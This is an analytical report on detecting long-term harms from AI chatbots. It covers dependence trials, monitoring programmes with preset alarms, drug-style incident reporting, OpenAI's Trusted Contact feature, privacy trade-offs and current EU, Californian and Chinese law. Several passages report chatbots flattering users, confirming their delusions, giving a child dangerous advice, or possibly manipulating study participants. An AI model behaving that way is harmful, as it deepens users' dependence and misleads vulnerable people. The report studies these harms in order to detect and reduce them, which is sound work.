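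Lee bounds, which Fréget and colleagues planned to use, estimate how far uneven dropout could distort the result. The two-week group kept more of its members, so the researcher removes the surplus, about 14% of those who finished, taking out the loneliest in one calculation and the least lonely in another. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, each removal shifts the group's average by about 0.25 standard deviations. The estimated fall in loneliness of 0.10 could then be anything from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.15. This is a worst case, and adjusting for people's first scores would narrow the range. Zhao and colleagues also found similar effects when they weighted the results to correct for dropout, but uneven dropout could still explain the whole result.

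In the model study, the team could use the company's records to check whether people who stopped answering surveys had also stopped using the chatbot. The team could also offer them a higher payment for a two-minute final survey, since even a few answers would give some idea of how they differ from people who kept responding.

Users who miss a feature in the old version can also switch to a competitor's chatbot within minutes, and the company's records won't show it. The team should still analyze everyone in their randomly assigned group, because people who switch differ from people who stay. Including the switchers makes the effect look smaller. If a fifth of each group mainly use another chatbot and the update has no effect on them, a true difference of 2 points shrinks to 1.6, and the required sample grows from 2,450 to about 3,800 per group.

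The company will probably want to make further updates during the six months. It is better to give those updates to both groups and the larger memory to only one. This measures the effect of the larger memory in a product that keeps changing, which is closer to what the company needs to know. If the company froze both versions instead, by the end it would be testing a product that nobody else uses. To measure the combined effect of all its updates, the company needs a holdout group that receives none of them except urgent fixes.

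### Whether early results predict later harm

Existing trials give some reason to doubt that results in week 1 predict those in week 26, though a company would save a lot of time if they did. The French participants found their conversations pleasant while they were becoming lonelier. In the student study, the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, according to UBC, and anyone comparing their messages would probably have picked it, yet it did less to reduce loneliness.

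Some effects may also appear late. In the pause study, the gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks. The two-week group showed no significant difference in feelings of competence and autonomy when the pause ended, but reported feeling more competent and autonomous two weeks later.

Researchers have to compare several updates to find out whether an early measure predicts later effects. They need to check whether the updates that raise scores most in week 1 also raise them most in week 26. A strong correlation between individual users' scores in those two weeks is little evidence of this, because a man who is very attached to his chatbot in week 1 will probably still be attached in week 26, whichever version he has. Each six-month study provides only one week-1 result and one week-26 result to compare, so a company might need ten studies before it could trust the early measure.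 Companies therefore have good reason to include the same early questions in every study from the start.

### Withholding a safer version, or testing a harmful one

Keeping a holdout group on the old version can harm those users if the new version is safer. If an update improves how the chatbot responds to suicidal users, both groups should get that improvement immediately. The study should vary only a feature whose effect is uncertain, such as the larger memory. If the board finds during the study that the new version clearly reduces harm, everyone should get it.

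If researchers suspect that a feature is harmful, giving it to people to count how many become dependent would be hard to defend. If users already have the feature, the company can instead remove it from a random half of them. This provides the same comparison and exposes fewer people to the suspected harm, though some users may miss the feature.

Holding an update back from some users exposes fewer people to any harm than releasing it to everyone, and makes the harm easier to find. These are good reasons to do the study, but a company shouldn't keep it secret or assume it needs nobody's permission just because it could have released the update to everyone without a study. The survey volunteers and anyone who links their health records can give individual consent. Asking each of the 220,000 people in the company's records would be harder, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused.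 At the least, the company should announce that it runs such studies, let people opt out and have an outside ethics committee approve the plan.

Mitchell and colleagues add that experiments need safeguards against models that manipulate participants. They also warn that removing names from transcripts doesn't solve every privacy problem, because people may reveal more in free text than they meant to.

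Teenagers and people in crisis are the hardest to include in experiments. Leaving them out protects them from the risks of an experiment, but they continue to use the product, and the experiment can't show how it affects them. A trial that removes a suspected risk, such as a chatbot's claims to have feelings, is easier to justify for these users than one that adds it.

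## How to run and judge a monitoring programme

A trial of one update ends after six months, but the chatbot keeps changing and gaining users, so a monitoring programme runs for as long as people use it. To do more than collect data, the programme needs named outcomes, alarm levels set in advance, someone who has to act when an alarm goes off, and a record of what happened next.

For user dependence among adults, a company's plan might look like this (the numbers are invented):

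1. Every three months, the company surveys 5,000 randomly chosen users about failed attempts to cut down and what they have lost through their use. Normally 2% of them are dependent.
2. An alarm goes off if the share exceeds 2.6%.
3. The head of safety then has 14 days to reverse a recent change, limit it, or explain to an outside board why she has done neither.
4. The company records the alarm, her decision and the results of the next two surveys.

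With 5,000 answers, chance alone would set off this alarm in fewer than one survey in 500. If dependence rose to 3%, a single survey would detect the rise about 95% of the time. Both figures are reliable only if the people who answer resemble those who don't.

The company should set the 2.6% figure in advance, because people who like an update can easily find reasons to dismiss a bad result. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before its release in April 2025, but OpenAI had no rule for how serious doubts had to be to stop a release. The duty to act matters just as much. Allan Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team three times, but nobody engaged with the details of his case.

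### Lessons from drug safety

Drug trials include too few people to find every rare side effect, so regulators also collect reports after a medicine goes on sale. In the UK, doctors and patients send them to the medicines regulator through the Yellow Card scheme. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposes a similar central platform for chatbots, where users, teachers and therapists could flag new kinds of harm. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting the Yellow Card scheme and recommends that regulators make such surveillance mandatory.

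Reports are good for discovering harms that nobody thought to measure. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports that users and people close to them submitted online between August 2025 and February 2026. Many described delusional beliefs, very heavy use and a chatbot that seemed to confirm the beliefs. The paper treats these accounts as an early signal, because nobody verified them and only people who wanted to report harm took part.

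The number of reports is a poor guide to the number of people harmed. Suppose a regulator receives 200 reports about a product. If one in ten affected people reports the harm, 2,000 people are affected, which is 0.2% of users if the product has a million users. If half of those affected report it, only 400 people are affected, which is 0.004% of users if the product has ten million. The first rate is 50 times the second, although the number of reports is the same.

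Publicity also changes how many reports come in. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a search of the OECD's incident records for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. In a December 2025 survey, 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information, twice as many as in 2024. If cases rose in proportion to users, there would have been 16 in 2025. The rest of the increase could come from chatbots becoming more dangerous, heavier use, or more journalists and lawyers looking for cases. The matches include lawsuits and general articles about how chatbots respond, so one death may appear more than once.

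Drug regulators partly make up for not knowing the number of users by comparing reports with one another. If 40 of 200 reports about one chatbot mention a lost friendship (20%), compared with 50 of 1,000 reports about all other chatbots (5%), the proportional reporting ratio is 20 / 5 = 4, which would justify a closer look. But if a billing error then brings in 600 complaints about the first chatbot, its share falls to 40 of 800, or 5%. The ratio drops to 1 and the warning disappears, even though the number of reported lost friendships hasn't changed.

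A chatbot company knows how long each account was active and which version it used, whereas a drug maker knows how much it sold but not how much people took. The company can therefore calculate rates that outsiders can't. Reports need a date to show which version was involved because a chatbot, unlike a pill, may change several times while someone is using it.

Cumulative harm is especially hard to report because the people affected may not notice it, as happened with the Turkish students who learned less with GPT Base. Li and colleagues recommend that reporting forms let people describe a sequence of events without having to identify a single harmful sentence. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised data on harmful episodes with independent researchers and health authorities, and to include worrying cases that ended well. Those cases would provide a comparison, which their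 own study of 19 chat logs lacked.

### The Watchtower proposal

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, adapt drug surveillance to AI systems. They argue that companies test their systems as if every user were a typical adult. Their alternative is a grid of six life stages, from early childhood to old age, and five factors that make harm more likely:

- the user doesn't understand what the system is;
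- she finds it hard to stop;
- she is still learning the skill that she hands over;
- she can turn a wrong answer into a serious decision;
- the system may replace the people in her life.

Fifteen of the thirty combinations carry a raised risk, including four of the five for people over 65. Outside evaluators would cover all thirty in three tiers. In the first, simulated users with different profiles would constantly probe the deployed system. In the second, specialists such as child psychologists and experts on ageing would examine what the simulations flagged. In the third, evaluators would monitor real use, with a separate baseline for each group.

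Separate baselines for different user groups are a good idea. If adults make up 95% of users and teenagers the rest, and the average session shortens from 30 to 29 minutes for adults but lengthens from 30 to 45 for teenagers, the overall average falls slightly, to 29.8 minutes. A company that tracked only the overall average would miss the change among teenagers.

Williams and Scurrell define coverage as the share of the grid that has an assigned test, a baseline and an alarm level. This makes gaps easy to find, but a single percentage can hide them. A company that covers 11 of the 15 high-risk combinations scores 73%, even if the four it leaves out are all the combinations for people over 65. The measure also counts a useless questionnaire the same as a good one. Williams and Scurrell acknowledge that audits can become rituals that produce documents without improving safety, and hope that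 a coverage measure will help prevent this.

Their rule for raising an alarm gives most weight to severity. One serious incident involving a highly vulnerable user would trigger action, while many minor events among less vulnerable users would not. This suits a case they cite, in which a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug, but not a harm made up of many mild signs. Elsewhere they recommend that regulators add up minor signals, so a programme needs both an urgent route for serious incidents and something like the cumulative-sum alarm for small, lasting changes.

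Williams and Scurrell, who were members of OpenAI's external red-teaming network, also go too far in claiming that slow harms are "undetectable in principle" with fixed content tests before release. Once a long trial has linked a pattern of replies to dependence, a short test can search for that pattern. The framework is still untested. They describe their five factors as hypotheses and leave later research to test whether each tier catches different faults.

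### Criteria for a good programme

A programme can cover every group and still respond too late, or raise so many alarms that staff ignore them. Five criteria give a fuller assessment than coverage alone.

| Criterion | How to measure it | How a weak programme could still look good |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults caught | Share of the faults in a test that set off an alarm | Its developers adjusted it to those same faults |
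| Detection delay | Time from the start of a harmful change to the first alarm | It leaves out the faults it never caught |
| False alarms | Alarms per year when nothing is wrong | Its alarm level is so high that it almost never goes off |
| Coverage of vulnerable groups | Share of these groups in which it could detect a change of a stated size | It counts a group as covered after 50 survey answers |
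| Less harm | Outcomes of users who received the response, compared with similar users who didn't | It counts the warnings it sent |

Detection delay and response time add up. If a faulty update harms *h* additional people a week, the total before the company fixes it is

*h* × (weeks until the alarm + weeks until the fix)

If the update harms 100 people a week, the alarm comes after five weeks and the fix takes another three, it harms 800 people in total. The company could spare 200 of them by detecting the fault two weeks sooner or by taking two weeks less to fix it. Agreeing in advance how to withdraw an update may be much cheaper than building a better detector.

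### Replaying old faults and planting new ones

To measure the first three criteria, a company needs faults whose start dates it knows. It can replay a past episode such as the GPT-4o update, which began rolling out on 24 April 2025. Staff feed stored records into the programme in order, starting several weeks before that date, so that on each simulated day the programme has only the data available at the time. OpenAI already knew by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong, so an alarm on the Tuesday would have added nothing.

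The replay should include quiet months, to count false alarms, and episodes that the developers did not use when they chose the alarm levels. There are few well-documented episodes, so the result will be imprecise. If a programme catches four out of five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 28% to over 99%. The result will also tend to overstate the success rate, because the known episodes are the ones that somebody noticed. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) models conversations on real cases, including addiction, anorexia, psychosis and suicide. Such simulations could supply more episodes, though simulated users may not behave like real ones.

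A company can also plant changes itself. The simplest way is to alter a copy of its data. Someone outside the monitoring team secretly picks a date, raises the share of flattering replies after that date from, say, 5% to 6.5%, and waits to see whether the team notices. This affects no users, but it tests only the calculations and the people who read the results.

A controlled trial can test the rest of the system. The company gives a random 5% of users a harmless change, such as making replies end with a question slightly less often, and doesn't tell the monitoring team who has it or when it starts. The company should change nothing on some of the planned dates, so that the team can't score well by raising the alarm constantly. If the team catches 16 of 20 planted changes, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%.

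For a more realistic test, the company could make the chatbot less flattering for some users and check whether the programme detects the improvement. If flattery falls but measured dependence stays the same, either the measure is insensitive or flattery was not causing much dependence.

Any measure of detection delay has to include the changes that the team never catches. Suppose the team catches four of five changes, after 5, 6, 8 and 30 days. The average delay for the four is about 12 days. If the team had also missed the slowest one, the average would have fallen to about 6 days, even though the programme had done worse. If each miss is counted as the longest delay, the median for all five changes is 8 days in both cases.

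### What to do after an alarm

The last criterion, whether the response reduced harm, has the least evidence behind it. For example, OpenAI says in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use, but the company gives no figures on whether people take one or feel better for it. If the reminder appears only after hours of continuous use, it would not help the woman who asks about her friend for twenty minutes every night. A company could test reminders by assigning them to users at random and measuring users' sleep and their time on other chatbots, because someone who closes ChatGPT may open Claude.

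Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began to introduce in May 2026, brings in another person. It works like this:

1. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person, and suggests ways for the user to get in touch first.
3. Trained reviewers examine the situation, with the aim of finishing within an hour.
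4. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and suggesting a check-in. The message includes no part of the conversation.

Human review should reduce false alarms, and the user chooses the contact in advance. But people who have lost touch with everyone may have nobody to name, and the feature covers only self-harm. OpenAI has published no results on whether contacts get in touch with users or whether users are safer afterwards. Its February update on mental health mentions "encouraging engagement from families" with parental controls, which suggests that parents use the controls but doesn't show that teenagers are better off.

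There is more evidence on changes to the chatbot itself. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) had 30 simulated users with different psychiatric vulnerabilities hold 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Worrying behaviour built up over several turns, and intervening when a conversation began to escalate reduced it. This supports acting before a reply is bad enough to block, though a study of simulated users can't show whether people benefit. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial with human participants found that a less warm chatbot made them less attached but no healthier.

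Li and colleagues recommend fitting the response to the pattern. If a chatbot keeps confirming one interpretation, it should express uncertainty and mention alternatives. If it keeps relying on a mistaken assumption about the user, it should ask her to correct it. Limiting the length of conversations would fix neither problem. They also warn against making the chatbot argue whenever a conversation becomes repetitive, citing a 2018 study which found that exposure to opposing views on social media could increase political polarisation. If the chatbot lectured the woman about her friend, she might switch to one that agrees with her.

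### Privacy, choice and cost

Monitoring people for signs of dependence can mean keeping months of their most private conversations, which is a serious objection to it. Li and colleagues warn that a safety system can create a new risk if it builds a psychological profile of every user, and they want companies to collect little data, delete it soon and ask for consent. Much of a monitoring programme doesn't need private conversations. The weekly questions that detect sycophancy involve no users, and volunteers can answer surveys about dependence. A company needs linked records mainly to find out which patterns of use lead to harm, and it can do that with a sample.

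Some users may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it might alert somebody. A man who would have told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts might then tell nobody. Trusted Contact is optional and warns the user first, which reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. If fewer people mentioned suicide after a company announced such alerts, users might be less distressed or just less willing to say so. An anonymous survey could help to tell these apart by asking people whether they had held something back.

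Adults may reasonably object that they never asked the company to judge how they spend their evenings. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) contrasts two legal approaches to intimate relationships with chatbots. The laws of New York and California leave the relationship to the user and intervene mainly in extreme cases such as suicide. China's draft rules treat users as vulnerable and try to build social values into the product.

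A programme can measure dependence without restricting anyone. When it finds a problem, the company can often change the product instead of restricting users, for example by withdrawing an update that made the chatbot more flattering. Some users liked the flattery, so withdrawing it isn't entirely neutral. But the company chose that behaviour, and reversing it interferes less with an adult's choices than locking her account after an hour. Li and colleagues likewise want stronger evidence of harm before a company uses more restrictive measures.

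Deciding who needs extra protection is harder. Williams and Scurrell want regulators to treat AI for older people as high-risk by default, which a healthy 70-year-old might find insulting. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise China's rules for using too simple a standard to identify vulnerable groups, and propose also considering a person's mental state. This would be more accurate than age, but companies would have to assess people's mental state. An optional setting that users or their doctors can turn on would avoid some of that intrusion, though it would miss people who don't recognise the problem.

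Small companies can't afford all of this. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored their deployed AI systems, and only 9% of small firms did. Small companies may also have too few users to detect rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 6,000, there is about a 43% chance that none of an app's 5,000 users will be affected, and one or two cases would be too few to reveal a pattern. Small companies would do better to pool reports and share a panel of volunteers, while the developer of the underlying model tests for drift. Li and colleagues suggest requiring more evidence for a permanent personal adviser than for a tool with one narrow task.

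### Who should have access to the data

A company that checks its own product has a reason to choose easy tests and keep bad results to itself. Williams and Scurrell therefore want evaluators who are financially independent of the company, rotate between clients and must report what they find. The table compares four ways to organise access.

| Arrangement | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
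| The company publishes aggregate statistics | Covers all users and reveals little about any of them | Outsiders can't check the figures or follow anyone over time |
| The user's phone or computer does the checks | The company doesn't receive a new profile of the user | Misses use on other devices |
| Volunteers share records and answer surveys | Links conversations to sleep, friendships and dependence | Volunteers differ from other users |
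| Independent researchers analyse the company's records in a secure system | Can test the company's own claims | Needs the company's agreement or a legal power |

Checks on a device protect privacy less than they seem to when the chatbot runs on the company's servers, because the company already has the conversation. They do avoid sending it additional information, such as whether someone uses chatbots late at night. For further protection, the phone can randomise its answer. It tosses a virtual coin, sends the true answer on heads, and sends "yes" or "no" with equal probability on tails. If the true answer is "yes" for a share *p* of phones, the company will receive "yes" from a share 0.5*p* + 0.25 of them. When 26% of phones send "yes", the company can work out that *p* is 2% without knowing which owners make up that 2%.

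With a million phones, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.09 percentage points. With 10,000 phones, the standard error is 0.9 points, which is far too large for measuring a share of 2%. The protection also weakens if the same phone sends a fresh answer every week, because the repeated answers gradually reveal its owner's true answer. The method is therefore good for one-time estimates across a large population but poor for tracking individuals over time.

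Volunteers are the best source of information on harm to individuals, and independent access to the records can show how much the volunteers differ from everyone else. Moore and colleagues add that companies should commit to publishing the results of their safety experiments, whatever those results are.

### What the law requires

Existing laws cover parts of such a programme, mostly for crises and serious incidents.

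| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duty | Does it require measuring long-term effects on users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Monitor how the system performs throughout its lifetime | Only where the Act's requirements for these systems make it necessary |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents | Not specifically |
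| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Follow crisis protocols, remind minors to take breaks, report crisis referrals | No |
| China's 2026 Measures | Providers of human-like services for continuing emotional interaction | Assess safety and take measures against addiction | Addiction is an explicit concern, but measures against it need not include follow-up of users |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Seven companies | Answer questions about their companion chatbots | No, it asks what they already measure |

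The EU AI Act's *Chapter IX* contains the broadest monitoring duty. Providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance, so waiting for complaints isn't enough. But the duty applies only to high-risk systems, which include tools for marking exams or screening job applicants but not most general chatbots.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the AI Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The European Union says it made the changes because technical standards were late and the burden on companies was heavier than expected.

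The amended Act also puts the EU's AI Office in sole charge of most systems whose provider developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. If such a system is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office. The AI Office can order a company to keep relevant data and give access to its systems, and it can appoint independent experts. A company that refuses an inspection risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover per day. These powers could give outsiders access, but only to check whether a company meets its duties under the Act, which do not include measuring dependence.

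Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public health, so very widespread dependence might qualify. Incident reporting is less suited to this harm than risk assessment, because a gradual loss of judgement may never produce an incident.

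The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires operators to remind minors, at least every three hours of continuous use, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that these reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and contain no personal information. The number of referrals could rise because more users are in crisis or because the operator has become better at detecting them. An earlier version of the bill also required regular third-party audits, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

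China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Article 2, as translated into Japanese in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating in order to offer continuing emotional interaction. It may be unclear whether this includes a general assistant used as a friend, and 董 and 汪 want clearer definitions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and older people. These rules come closest to addressing user dependence directly, but a provider can take measures against addiction, such as reminders, without finding out whether its users became less dependent.

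The Federal Trade Commission began its inquiry in September 2025 with orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.AI. It asked how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers before and after release. The companies have to answer, but they could truthfully say that they don't measure long-term effects.
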